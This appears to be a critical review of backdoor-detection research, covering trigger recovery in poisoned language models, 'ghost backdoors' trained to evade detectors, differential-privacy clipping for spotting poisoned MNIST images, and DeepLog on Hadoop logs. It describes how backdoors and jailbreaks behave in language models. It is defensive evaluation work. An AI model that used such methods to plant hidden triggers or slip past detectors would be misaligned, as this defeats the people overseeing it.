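A separate experiment suggests that the leak is less useful when the trigger is a topic or attitude. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) built a backdoor that responds to prompts expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers drew 512 short outputs from the model without giving it a prompt. Only one related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have triggered it. The experiment did not test Microsoft's full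 scanner, which uses formatting markers and 510 settings, but it shows that a model doesn't always readily output poisoned material. A topic may also leave no recurring string for the scanner to collect.

### Searching for a trigger when the behaviour is known

In ToxScreen, Hughes and colleagues give the defender the model's weights and say which behaviour to worry about, but provide no training data or clean reference model. The collection uses six starting models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and each configuration has a clean counterpart trained on the same data without the poison.

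The simplest method tries words one by one. It inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, along with the real trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranked these candidates by attack success rate, which required about 3.6 million replies for each model. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Three methods that use gradients to search for a trigger never found it. They found jailbreaks instead, which are phrases that defeat a model's safeguards without using the planted backdoor.

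Because the list includes the real trigger, the test measures whether a detector can recognize a trigger more than whether it can find one. The difference is modest for a single-token trigger, since a defender could try the whole vocabulary, but a complete list of phrases of several words is not feasible. Hughes and colleagues also inserted each token at the position used in training, which a defender would have to guess.

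The claim that the method recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective holds only if "effective" means clearly more effective than random words. On one safety classifier, 97% of the random tokens made the model label harmful messages as safe, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. On a model trained to refuse harmful requests, the real trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model that fails so easily is suspicious anyway. This is useful to a buyer, but it doesn't show whether anyone planted a backdoor.

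To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they measure how strongly changes in the input affect the link between the model's weights and the behaviour, a quantity they call σ₁. For each candidate c, they calculate:

ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it

Most planted triggers had a ratio below 0.80, while most jailbreak-like words with high success rates were above it. The result is promising, but the paper gives the threshold as 0.70 in its methods and 0.80 in its results. A test on new models with a threshold fixed in advance would be more convincing.

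The paper reports the strongest backdoor for each of 24 combinations of behaviour and starting model, but 6 of these backdoors succeeded on fewer than half of triggered prompts. Backdoors meant to make a model's answers negative succeeded on only 5% of triggered prompts for the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% for the 70-billion-parameter one. An evaluator should use each model's success rate to decide whether to include it in a test of trigger recovery.

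Triggers based on meaning create another scoring problem. Hughes and colleagues trained models with various ways of referring to Joe Biden as the trigger, then tested them with his exact name, which the models had not seen in training. On one model, the names Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97%. A detector that reports "Barack Obama" has found a working trigger but not the planted one, so the evaluator needs to decide beforehand whether to count that as a detection.

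Qin, Hua and colleagues worked only on triggers of this kind, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. They also assumed that the defender knows the harmful action. They searched for changes to the model's activations that would produce the action, then compared those changes with interpretable features. This method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

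Hughes and colleagues also built "ghost backdoors", which could help test detectors against an adaptive attacker. During training, they kept the model's activations and outputs on clean prompts close to those of an unmodified copy. Backdoors for negative answers still worked on about 68% of triggered prompts, excluding the 8-billion-parameter models, which lost roughly half of their general ability. The success rate of backdoors against refusal fell from about 39% to 9%. Testing whether ghost backdoors fool a detector would require running the detector on the models that still work.

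### What the benchmarks cover

Hughes and colleagues compare ToxScreen with five earlier collections: PoisonBench, BackdoorLLM, ELBA-Bench, PADBench and PoisonForge. Their table counts only features relevant to open-ended writing.

| Benchmark | Trigger types | Attacker's behaviours | Varies trigger position | Varies poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonBench | 1 | 2 | No | Yes |
| BackdoorLLM | 5 | 3 | No | No |
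| ELBA-Bench | 5 | 2 | No | No |
| PADBench | 4 | 0 | No | No |
| PoisonForge | 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| ToxScreen | 5 | 4 | Yes | Yes |

BackdoorLLM (2025) offers a wide range of triggers but can't be used to measure how detection changes with the amount of poison. This comparison of benchmarks comes from the paper for a competing one, so it needs some caution. That paper also contradicts itself about PoisonForge, which varies the poisoning rate according to the paper's table but not according to the text. ToxScreen covers rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, but most of its models use 10%.

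A benchmark can have many types of trigger that differ little from one another. Five kinds of inserted phrase would mostly test one ability, so a benchmark made only of word triggers can't show whether a detector catches a writing style, a topic or a trigger hidden in a tool's result. ToxScreen goes somewhat beyond words, with one trigger based on youth slang and another that is any discussion of a particular person. Hughes and colleagues consider triggers that depend on the model's awareness of its situation the most dangerous, but their collection doesn't include any.

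## Comparing detection with and without differential privacy

Most detectors in the tests so far examine existing data or models. Du and colleagues instead change the training so that the model's loss separates poisoned images from clean ones. They do this with differential privacy, which computer scientists developed to protect the people whose records are in a dataset. To test the idea, an evaluator trains models with and without differential privacy on the same poisoned data. Differentially private training combines clipping and noise, so the evaluator has to separate their effects.

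### The guarantee

Differential privacy limits how far one record can affect the outcome of a computation. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, call two training sets adjacent if they are identical except for one example, which is present in one set and absent from the other. A randomised training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all adjacent datasets d and d′ and any set S of possible trained models:

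Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

If ε is 0.1, adding or removing one digit image can make any outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. The factor is about 2.7 for an ε of 1 and 22,000 for an ε of 10, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Abadi and colleagues prefer a δ below 1 divided by the number of records, which is about 0.000017 for the 60,000 MNIST images. Du and colleagues use 0.00001.

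Differential privacy's guarantee covers one record and weakens quickly for groups. With an ε of 0.01, one digit can change a probability by about 1%, but 600 digits together can change it by a factor of e^6, or about 400. This matters for backdoors because attackers rarely rely on a single poisoned example.

### One step of DP-SGD

Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). For each training example, the gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that shows how the example's loss responds to a small change in that weight. Training averages the gradients over a batch of examples, moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction, and repeats. DP-SGD, the private version by Abadi and colleagues, changes each step as follows:

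1. Draw a random batch in which each of the N examples has a chance of L/N of appearing. With a typical batch of 200 digits out of 60,000, the chance is 1 in 300.
2. Compute the gradient g of each example separately.
3. Clip it by dividing g by max(1, ‖g‖ / C), where ‖g‖ is its length and C is the clipping bound. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, and one of length 0.3 stays as it is.
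4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the total, and divide by L.
5. Move the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

Clipping limits how much any one example can contribute, and the noise hides whether it contributed. Because the noise is proportional to C, the privacy guarantee depends on σ, the batch sampling and the number of steps, but not on C.

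A calculation called a privacy accountant adds up the privacy loss over all the training steps. In one example from Abadi and colleagues, each batch contains 1% of the data, σ is 4, δ is 0.00001 and training takes 10,000 steps. Their accountant gives an ε of 1.26, while the best earlier method gives 9.34 for the same training. A paper that reports ε should therefore name its accounting method.

### Why loss might expose poison

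A large network can memorise rare examples, including poisoned ones, so that their loss is no longer high. Differential privacy limits how much any single example can change the model, so the model should stay close to the one that clean data alone would have produced. It would then fit ordinary digits well but have a high loss on rare ones. Du and colleagues state this formally in their Theorem 2.

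The theorem starts with n clean examples from some distribution and adds c arbitrary outliers. All losses lie between 0 and 1. An outlier is an example whose loss under the best possible model is at least T above the average for clean data. The theorem also assumes that private training approaches the best possible model as the dataset grows, and it uses ξ(n, ε, δ) for the largest remaining difference in expected loss on any example. Then, with probability at least 1 − γ:

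Expected loss on an outlier − expected loss on clean data ≥ T − 2 × [ξ(n, ε, δ) + √(n(e^ε − 1 + δ)² × ln(2/γ) / 2) + e^(cε) − 1 + c × e^(cε) × δ]

Outliers keep most of their extra loss as long as all the terms in the square brackets are small. Stronger privacy increases ξ, because noise slows learning, but decreases the other terms. Du and colleagues conclude that an intermediate ε works best, and that the best ε is smaller when there are more outliers.

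The bound is far too loose to support this advice for a dataset like MNIST, though the advice is sensible qualitatively. Since losses lie between 0 and 1, T cannot exceed 1, so the bracket must be below 0.5 for the theorem to guarantee any difference. With n = 60,000 and γ = 0.05, the square-root term is about 333 × (e^ε − 1 + δ). Even if every other term were zero, ε would have to be below roughly 0.0015. With 600 outliers and the paper's δ, the limit falls to about 0.0005. At an ε of 1, the theorem's lower bound on the difference is below −1,100, although the difference between two such losses can never be less than −1.

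No useful model has an ε near these values. The paper's experiments use 60 epochs and batches of 200, which by a rough calculation gives an ε of about 0.2 when σ is 10. Reducing ε to 0.0015 would require a σ in the hundreds or more, but in the experiments the model already failed to converge well at a σ of 50.

Du and colleagues check one assumption, that noisy training approaches the best possible model. They trained private models on random subsets of MNIST and compared their test losses with that of a model trained on all the data. Each point in their graph averages nine private models, three trained on each of three subsets. The gap in loss narrowed with more data and with a larger ε, as the theorem assumes. This supports the assumption about ξ but doesn't tighten the rest of the bound.

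The theorem also has no counterpart for ordinary training. Even a tight version would show only that private training separates outliers from clean data, and ordinary training might separate them just as well. Finding out whether privacy improves detection therefore requires experiments.

### Three arms

The comparison needs three groups of models, or arms:

| Arm | Clipping | Noise | What it adds to the comparison |
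|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | None | How well loss works as a detector by itself |
| Clipping only | Each gradient, to C | σ = 0 | The effect of limiting each example |
| Clipping and noise | Each gradient, to the same C | σ above 0 | The further effect of noise |

Without the middle arm, which clips gradients but adds no noise, a test can't show whether clipping or noise is responsible for a change in detection. Du and colleagues include this arm in both of their MNIST experiments. It has to clip each example's gradient separately, as DP-SGD does. Abadi and colleagues point out that clipping is also common in training without privacy, where clipping the averaged gradient is usually enough. But clipping only the average would not stop one poisoned image from dominating its batch.

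In the running example, the evaluator poisons MNIST once, saves the list of altered images, and uses the same images, architecture and seeds for the starting weights in every arm. After training, the evaluator computes the final model's loss on each of the 60,000 images with its training label, without clipping or noise. Ranking the images by loss gives AUPR and AUROC. Clean accuracy and attack success rate show whether there was still a backdoor to find.

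The classifier in Du and colleagues' backdoor experiment has two convolutional layers and a final layer that classifies the digit. They trained the private versions for 60 epochs with C = 1, a learning rate of 0.15 and batches of 200. They don't state the ordinary classifier's settings separately, so a replication should set and report them.

### Results on the poisoned digits

The table shows results, as percentages, for all three arms at each poisoning rate. Du and colleagues tried four noise scales from 0.005 to 0.1 with C = 1, and the noise rows show results for the scale with the highest AUPR.

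| Poisoning rate | Training | AUPR | AUROC | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Ordinary | 73.01 | 99.26 | 98.93 | 47.85 |
| 0.5% | Clipping only | 91.22 | 99.92 | 97.66 | 0.23 |
| 0.5% | Clipping and noise, σ = 0.005 | 92.64 | 99.90 | 97.57 | 0.17 |
| 1% | Ordinary | 27.02 | 95.23 | 98.95 | 97.12 |
| 1% | Clipping only | 92.11 | 99.88 | 97.84 | 0.35 |
| 1% | Clipping and noise, σ = 0.05 | 95.11 | 99.94 | 97.80 | 0.37 |
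| 5% | Ordinary | 14.85 | 78.88 | 99.11 | 98.10 |
| 5% | Clipping only | 95.33 | 99.79 | 97.46 | 0.30 |
| 5% | Clipping and noise, σ = 0.1 | 95.33 | 99.82 | 97.34 | 0.39 |

Clipping and noise make poisoned images much easier to detect. At a poisoning rate of 1%, about 2,800 clean images rank above a given poisoned one on average after ordinary training. Clipping reduces that number to about 70, and the best noise setting reduces it to about 35.

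Nearly all of the gain in AUPR comes from clipping. At a rate of 1%, clipping alone produced 65 of the 68 points gained. At 5%, it produced the whole gain, and none of the four noise scales beat it. Noise looks most useful at 1%, where all four scales raised AUPR two to three points above clipping alone.

Even that gain is uncertain. Each figure is a single result, and the table compares the best of four noisy models with one clipped model. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, AUPR was 92.24 with σ = 0.01, 90.76 with σ = 0.05 and 92.16 with σ = 0.1. This fall and rise looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of the added noise. Du and colleagues say that higher poisoning rates need more noise for the best improvement. The best σ rises from 0.005 to 0.05 to 0.1 across the table, but at 5% it only matches the result without noise.

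### Is this differential privacy?

Clipping without noise isn't differentially private for any finite ε. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) also says that clipping alone offers no formal privacy, but adds that many poisoning attacks do much worse against it. The middle arm therefore shows that most of the benefit in this experiment does not depend on privacy.

The noisy models offer hardly any more protection. Du and colleagues report σ for them but not ε, and such small noise implies an enormous ε. In the best setting at a poisoning rate of 1%, σ is 0.05. If one poisoned image has a clipped gradient of length 1, noise would have to reach 20 standard deviations in the right direction to imitate its contribution, which in practice never happens. So someone who knew the rest of the batch and saw the noisy total could tell whether the image was in it. If the image has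 a 1 in 300 chance of being in the batch, this single step implies an ε of nearly 200. An ε that large allows a probability to change by a factor with more than 80 digits, and the training has 18,000 such steps.

In the table's results, clipping each example's gradient improves detection, and adding a little noise does no obvious harm. This is useful to someone cleaning a dataset, who may not care about privacy. But a company that also wants privacy would not get it with so little noise. It would have to train with much more, and these results don't show how well detection would work then.

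Du and colleagues also point out that the privacy guarantee covers only training. The detection step examines the original records and flags some of them, with no privacy protection. In a medical dataset, for example, a list of flagged patients could be sensitive.

### Why clipping works so well here

Once a network fits most clean digits, their gradients are small, but a 3 labelled as a 4 still has a large gradient. As an invented example, suppose that in a batch of 200 images each clean gradient has length 0.1 and each poisoned one has length 10. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the batch contains about two poisoned images. Their gradients can add up to a length of 20, about as much as the 198 clean gradients can. After clipping with C = 1, the two poisoned gradients can add up to at most 2.

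Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, compared the gradients of poisoned and clean images of clothing during training and found that the poisoned images' gradients were longer and pointed in different directions. In one test, the ratio of poisoned to clean gradient lengths was greater when they continued training a network that had already learned the clean images, because the clean gradients had become smaller. *Amulet* (2025), a software library for testing defences, cites a separate analysis that attributes DP-SGD's benefit against poisoning to clipping alone.

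In the ordinary models, AUPR fell from 73% to 27% to 15% as the attack success rate rose from 48% to 97% to 98%. Models that learned the backdoor better had a lower loss on poisoned images. The attack success rate was below 0.5% in every clipped model, so these models had hardly learned the backdoor. They still classified a marked 3 as a 3, so a marked 3 labelled 4 had a high loss.

The detector therefore flags examples whose labels differ from the predictions of a nearly backdoor-free model, so it will probably miss clean-label poison, whose labels are correct.

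Clipping lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point at a poisoning rate of 1%. Du and colleagues describe the loss as small, but the number of errors on the 10,000 clean test digits roughly doubled, from 105 to 216. A company could use a clipped model only to find the poison, then remove the flagged images and train an ordinary model on the rest for deployment, but it would need to test that model separately for backdoors.

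Clipping may also only delay learning of the backdoor. It makes the training steps smaller, so a clipped model has made less progress after 60 epochs than an ordinary one with the same learning rate. To check this, an evaluator can train the clipping-only model for longer or with a higher learning rate, and measure AUPR and attack success during training. If the clipped model eventually learns the backdoor too, the method depends on stopping at the right time, and someone with an unknown dataset would have to guess when that is.

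A second set of results covers clipping bounds from 0.5 to 3, with σ fixed at 0.5. The attack success rate stayed below 0.5% at every bound. At a poisoning rate of 5%, AUPR was between 95% and 96% for bounds up to 1, but fell to 93.26% at a bound of 2 and 89.51% at 3. At a poisoning rate of 1%, AUPR was highest at a bound of 2 (93.49%) and fell to 88.05% at 3.

These figures combine the effects of clipping and noise. In Abadi and colleagues' algorithm, the noise has a standard deviation of σC, so raising C from 0.5 to 3 also raises the noise from 0.25 to 1.5. (Du and colleagues omit the factor C from the noise in their summary of the algorithm. The two versions agree only when C is 1, so anyone repeating the experiment needs to state which one they use.) Repeating the series with σ = 0 would show how loose the clipping can be before the backdoor returns. It must return at some value of C,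 because a bound far above the length of any gradient clips nothing and leaves ordinary training.

### An outlier test in which noise matters

The paper's other MNIST experiment contains no backdoor. Du and colleagues replaced some of the training digits with letters from the notMNIST collection and trained an autoencoder on the mixture. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, so its loss is the reconstruction error. The letters should be harder to reconstruct than the digits, unless the network has also learned to reconstruct letters.

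The table shows the AUPR, in percent, for finding the letters in the training data. The top row is ordinary training without clipping, and σ = 0 is clipping without added noise.

| σ | 0.1% letters | 0.5% letters | 5% letters | 10% letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 99.92 | 92.12 | 84.33 | 72.16 |
| 0 | 99.89 | 98.30 | 83.86 | 77.80 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 94.92 | 90.79 | 85.41 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 98.44 | 92.23 | 85.56 |
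| 1 | 100 | 98.28 | 94.92 | 81.87 |
| 5 | 99.87 | 98.51 | 96.78 | 95.25 |
| 10 | 90.24 | 91.88 | 96.60 | 97.07 |
| 50 | 65.94 | 70.34 | 86.58 | 88.49 |

With 10% letters, clipping raised AUPR by less than 6 points, and the best noise scale raised it by another 19. With 5% letters, clipping alone did not improve AUPR, and noise added up to 13 points. These effects are much larger than in the backdoor test, though the 10% column still has an unexplained dip at σ = 1. With 0.1% letters, detection was already almost perfect with ordinary training, so there was little room for improvement.

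Du and colleagues attribute the baseline's decline to the number of letters in each batch. At 0.5%, a batch of 200 contains one letter on average, so the network regularly has a chance to learn from them. At 10%, it contains 20. After clipping, each letter can affect the weights no more than a digit can, but 20 similar images in every batch still form a pattern the network can learn. Strong noise may hide that pattern while leaving the much more common digits recognisable.

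The batch count can't be the whole explanation, because a poisoning rate of 5% puts ten marked digits in each batch, and clipping was still enough to stop the classifier from learning them. The loss probably matters too. A poisoned digit has the wrong label, so its loss is high unless the classifier learns the trigger. But a letter has strokes much like a digit's, so an autoencoder that becomes very good at digits may reconstruct letters reasonably well without learning much from them. Noise makes the autoencoder worse at reconstruction in general, and may affect the unfamiliar letters most.

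The same autoencoders were also tested on novelty detection, where the task was to pick out 1,000 new letters mixed with 10,000 new digits. The test images were the same each time, so the chance level was always 9.1% and the results are easier to compare across columns. With ordinary training, AUPR fell from 99.77% with 0.1% letters in the training data to 68.14% with 10%. At 10%, clipping raised AUPR to 74.74% and a σ of 10 raised it to 97.46%, so the benefit extends to letters that the network has never seen.

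A σ of 10 also gives strong formal privacy, unlike the noise in the backdoor test, with an ε of roughly 0.2 by the same calculation as before. But the theorem still doesn't explain the improvement, because with 6,000 letters its group term e^(cε) is enormous.

Too much noise makes detection worse, and the limit depends on the number of outliers. At σ = 10, AUPR was almost 10 points below the baseline with 0.1% letters, but it was the best result in the table with 10%. Du and colleagues say that models with σ = 50 did not converge well, and their AUPR fell to 65.94% with 0.1% letters. With 5% or 10% letters, even those models did better than models trained the ordinary way.

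This makes σ hard to choose, because a company looking for outliers doesn't know how many there are. Du and colleagues recommend starting with a small amount of noise, which is generally safe, and increasing it only as long as the model converges. In their table, a σ of 5 would have been a good compromise, since it was within two points of the best result in every column. Because this is only known in hindsight, the setting needs a test on other data before anyone treats it as a default. Du and colleagues also caution that examples making up 10% of a dataset may be a normal part of it that the model should learn.

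### The cost of training

Du and colleagues report that each epoch could take up to 80 times as long with differential privacy as without it, on V100 data-centre graphics processors. DP-SGD is slower because it requires the length of every example's gradient, while ordinary training requires only the total gradient for a batch, which software can compute efficiently.

Leaving out the noise would save almost no time, according to *Scalable and Efficient Training of Large Convolutional Neural Networks with Differential Privacy* (2022), because per-example clipping is the bottleneck. The paper proposes a faster way to clip that gives exactly the same accuracy as standard software, so using it need not change the comparison.

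The factor of 80 also depends on the software and hardware of the time. The example code in *differentially private sgd*, a page from the Optax library of training algorithms, trains an MNIST classifier privately in a few seconds per epoch on an ordinary graphics processor. Computing time is no longer a good reason to skip repeated runs for small networks like the ones in these tests.

### What a fair comparison has to report

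A detection paper should first report ε, together with δ, the accounting method and how the software draws its batches. Sampling matters because Abadi and colleagues' analysis assumes that each example enters a batch independently, while programmers often shuffle the data and cut it into equal batches. If σ is zero, the paper should state that the model has no privacy guarantee. Jayaraman and Evans (2019) found in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* that developers often choose a large ε to keep the model accurate, with little understanding of how much privacy remains. The remaining privacy is even harder to judge when a detection paper gives only σ.

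Repeated runs matter most when comparing clipping alone with clipping and noise, since the differences on the poisoned digits are only a few points. With ten seeds, three arms and three poisoning rates, an evaluator has to train 90 models, or more if there are several noise scales. Each seed should select the same poisoned images and starting weights in all three arms. The evaluator can then report the average difference between arms and its spread, which is more informative than a separate average for each arm.

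The private and non-private models also need separate tuning. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, describes DP-SGD as highly sensitive to the clipping bound, noise, learning rate and batch size. Optax's non-private MNIST example reaches about 99% accuracy with a learning rate of 0.1 over 20 epochs, while one of its private versions reaches about 95% with a rate of 0.25 over 15 epochs. Using the same settings for both could handicap either model. An evaluator can report two comparisons, one with identical settings to isolate the effect of clipping and noise, and one with each model at its best settings.

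In the second comparison, the evaluator must choose the best noise scale using something a real user could measure, such as accuracy on a small set of trusted digits. If the evaluator instead picks the scale with the highest AUPR, the arm without differential privacy should get the same number of tuning attempts, and the final results should come from a newly poisoned dataset.

The last requirement is a non-private model with the same clean accuracy as the private one. In the 1% test, the ordinary model had an accuracy of 98.95% and the clipped one 97.84%, so the clipped model may detect poison better only because it has learned less overall. The evaluator can save copies of the ordinary model throughout its training, choose the one closest to 97.84%, and rank the training images by its loss. A smaller network or one with stronger conventional regularisation (other ways of discouraging memorisation)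 would provide further checks. If the early copy also had an AUPR of about 92%, stopping early would detect poison about as well with a fraction of the computation. If its AUPR were much lower, that would be good evidence that clipping has a more specific effect than limiting how well the model fits.

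## Differential privacy tested on real system logs

Du and colleagues also tried differentially private training on logs from the Hadoop file system, which splits large files into blocks and spreads them over many machines. The logs are the messages the system writes as it runs. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2009) first used this dataset in *Detecting Large-Scale System Problems by Mining Console Logs* to find system faults automatically.

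The logs come from 203 rented machines in Amazon's cloud that ran Hadoop jobs for 48 hours and wrote more than 11 million entries. Each entry names a block, so researchers can group the entries into 575,059 sessions, one per block. Hadoop experts labelled 16,838 sessions (2.9%) abnormal and the rest normal. The abnormal sessions include failed writes and sessions with missing or extra messages, but nobody planted a backdoor in the logs.

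### How DeepLog flags a session

The detector in the test is DeepLog, which Du, Li and colleagues (2017), in *DeepLog*, based on the order in which messages normally follow one another. (Min Du is the first author of both papers.) It first strips out details such as times and file names, so that each message becomes one of 29 numbered event types. It then learns to predict the next event from the most recent ones. With a window of three events, the normal session 22, 5, 11, 9, 11, 26 gives three training examples:

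- After 22, 5, 11 comes 9.
- After 5, 11, 9 comes 11.
- After 11, 9, 11 comes 26.

The Hadoop tests used a window of ten. The model is an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences, and it estimates how likely each event type is to come next. Suppose the probabilities are 70% for event 26, 20% for event 5, 8% for event 9 and 1% for event 11. DeepLog accepts the next event if it is among the k most likely. It would therefore flag event 9 with k = 2 but accept it with k = 3. One flagged event makes the whole session abnormal, so a higher k means fewer false alarms but more missed faults.

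### The result and its baseline

Du and colleagues trained DeepLog on 4,855 normal sessions, both in the ordinary way and with DP-SGD at a clipping bound of 1 and several noise scales. They tested on the other 553,366 normal sessions and all 16,838 abnormal ones. The ordinary model's F1 score ranged from 90.38% at k = 20 to 93.81% at k = 10. The best private model reached 96.29%, about 2.5 points above the ordinary model's best score.

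The gain is smaller against DeepLog's published result. The last column of the table shows F, recomputed as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) with 16,838 abnormal sessions.

| Model | Missed faults (FN) | False alarms (FP) | Reported F | Recomputed F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLog, as published in 2017 | 619 | 833 | 96% | 95.7% |
| With DP, σ = 1, k = 18 | 383 | 762 | 96.28% | 96.6% |
| With DP, σ = 0.25, k = 15 | 123 | 1,040 | 96.29% | 96.6% |

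On these counts, differential privacy adds about one point. With σ = 1, the private model misses fewer faults and raises fewer false alarms than the published one. With σ = 0.25, it misses 496 fewer faults but raises 207 more false alarms. Du and colleagues consider this a good trade, because an administrator can check a false alarm, while a missed fault may cause serious damage before anyone notices it.

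The recomputed values for the private models don't match the reported ones. They would match exactly, at 96.28% and 96.29%, if the test set had 15,200 abnormal sessions, the number the 2017 paper lists for its own test. Du and colleagues give 16,838 and don't explain the difference. With 15,200 sessions, the published DeepLog counts give 95.3%, so the gain is still about one point.

The ordinary model is also a weak baseline. It missed more than a thousand faults even at k = 10, while the DeepLog model in the 2017 paper missed 619. That paper also tested a much simpler predictor, which only counts how often each event follows the previous one. This predictor missed 739 faults and raised 1,360 false alarms, giving an F of 93.9%, about the same as the best ordinary DeepLog model in the later paper. The two DeepLog models differ in size, with 64 memory units per layer by default in the 2017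 model and 256 in the later one.

Le and Zhang (2022), in *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning*, also retrained DeepLog on this dataset and got an F of 90.8%, though with a different split of the sessions. DeepLog's F has varied by about five points between research teams and set-ups, far more than the one point gained from differential privacy.

### Who chose k and σ?

Du and colleagues varied k and σ and reported the combinations with the highest F on the test sessions. They mention no separate validation set, so they appear to have chosen both settings using the test labels. They chose the ordinary model's k in the same way, but that model had no noise scale to vary, so it had fewer chances to score well by luck.

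The range of k may also have limited the ordinary model. It did better at lower values of k, and its best result, 93.81%, came at 10, the lowest value that Du and colleagues mention. The 2017 paper's default was 9. Without results below 10, it isn't clear whether the model could have done better.

A company with unlabelled logs couldn't choose k this way. The 2017 paper suggests mapping the normal paths through each task and setting k to the largest number of branches at any point, which requires no fault labels. That rule may not suit a private model, since noise makes normal events less predictable. A fairer test would set aside some normal sessions and choose k separately for each model, so that both raise false alarms at about the same rate on those sessions. The evaluator could then compare how many faults each model misses.

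The choice between the two private models also depends on how common faults are. They tie in the table only because nearly 3% of the test sessions are abnormal. If only 0.1% were abnormal and the error rates stayed the same, the private model with σ = 1 would have an F of 58% and the one with σ = 0.25 would have 51%, compared with 56% for the published DeepLog.

Le and Zhang found the same effect when they removed sessions to change the share of abnormal ones. As that share rose from 1% to 15%, DeepLog's recall stayed at about 99% and its false positive rate at about 0.6%, but its F rose from 78% to 98%.

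### Training data without outliers

DeepLog's training set contains only sessions that the experts labelled normal. Unlike the MNIST training sets, it has no planted outliers for clipping and noise to suppress. The test therefore measures how well a model trained on clean data recognises new faults, and doesn't show whether differential privacy would stop the model from learning from poisoned examples.

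Du and colleagues attribute the gain to the private model not overfitting to outliers, and so ranking abnormal events lower. But the only outliers a model could have overfitted to are rare normal sessions and any faulty ones that the experts mislabelled. A simpler possible explanation is that the ordinary model, which trained for 100 epochs on fewer than 5,000 sessions, may have become overconfident about the few most likely events, leaving the order of the rest close to arbitrary. If so, anything that limits overfitting might help, including fewer epochs or a smaller network, but Du and colleagues don't compare the private model with these alternatives.

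The paper's discussion of the log results also doesn't separate the effect of clipping from that of noise, and it gives no ε. At σ = 0.25, any formal privacy guarantee would be weak, and it would probably cover less than a whole session. With a window of ten, a session of 22 events gives 12 training examples. The guarantee would normally apply to only one of them, although a user or an attacker would usually contribute whole sessions.

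### Criticism of the Hadoop logs

The number of sessions makes the dataset look more varied than it is. Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger analysed the logs in *anomaly detection log datasets*, a code repository, and counted 575,061 sessions but only 26,814 different sequences of events. If sessions are compared only by how many events of each type they contain, 666 different patterns remain, and one of them accounts for 52% of all sessions.

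Many abnormal sessions also contain identical sequences. In the repository's numbering, 1,643 consist of event 5 followed by event 22, and another 1,307 consist of the same two events in reverse. Changing how a detector classifies either sequence therefore changes its number of correct answers by more than a thousand. The 496 extra faults that the private model caught could therefore come from a few repeated sequences. Reporting errors per distinct sequence as well as per session would show whether they do.

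Le and Zhang warn that engineers may have made mistakes when labelling logs like these by hand. Nine sequences in the repository appear with both labels, which is some direct evidence of such mistakes. These sequences cover only 31 sessions, too few to explain the roughly 1,150 errors that each private model makes. But this check only finds conflicts between identical sequences, so the number of wrong labels could be higher.

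Simple methods also do very well on this dataset. One rule in the repository flags any session that has an event type or a length not seen in training. It caught 54% of the faults with only 148 false alarms. A slightly more elaborate method, from the same research group's repository *count vector clustering*, counts how often each event type occurs in a session, ignoring their order, and flags the session if its counts are too far from those of every training session. On a test set with the same numbers of normal and abnormal sessions as Du and colleagues used, it missed 12 faults and raised 376 false alarms, for an F of 98.9%. It made about a third as many errors as the private version of DeepLog.

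This comparison also has a problem with settings. The researchers don't explain in their instructions for the counting method how they chose its threshold, and for a second version of the data they state that they used the threshold that gave the best detection. The method scored only 95.6% on the original logs when trained on a random 1% of the normal sessions. Even so, it comes close to the private DeepLog model in one test and beats it in the other, without using the order of events.

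Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger reached a similar conclusion about six public log datasets in *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets* (2023). They found that most of the anomalies have little to do with the order of events and can be detected without advanced methods. A one-point gain for DeepLog on the Hadoop logs is therefore weak evidence that differential privacy helps a model learn sequences.

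The version of the data can also affect results. The original logs have 12.6 million lines by the repository's count, while Le and Zhang used a version with 11.2 million. Another popular version has no timestamps, so evaluators can't use it to train on earlier sessions and test on later ones. On logs from the Blue Gene/L supercomputer, Le and Zhang found that DeepLog's F was 93% when they split the data at random but 43% when they trained on earlier logs and tested on later ones. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares test procedures on the Hadoop and Blue Gene/L logs while keeping the detectors fixed.

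### Adding a backdoor to the logs

An evaluator could use the Hadoop logs to test backdoor detection on real data, but would first have to change DeepLog's threat model. The 2017 paper assumes that attackers can't tamper with the logs, but poisoning requires an attacker who can influence at least some training sessions. For example, a user might run jobs that produce a chosen sequence of log messages.

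The trigger could be a rare but harmless sequence of events, and the attacker would try to make DeepLog accept a particular fault whenever it follows the trigger. The evaluator would plant sessions with the trigger just before the fault and label them normal. A 1% poisoning rate would mean altering about 49 of the 4,855 training sessions. Before testing any detector, the evaluator would check that the ordinary model accepts the fault after the trigger and still flags it elsewhere.

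The test would then need the following:

- **The three arms of the MNIST comparison.** All of them would use the same poisoned sessions.
- **A score for finding the poison.** Each training session could get the loss of its least expected event, and AUPR would show how well this score separates the planted sessions from the rest.
- **A separate score for the backdoor.** This is the attack success rate, here the share of triggered faults that the trained model accepts.
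- **Settings chosen without the answer key.** Normal sessions from a later period could set k. The evaluator would choose σ on a different trigger and report ε for whole sessions.
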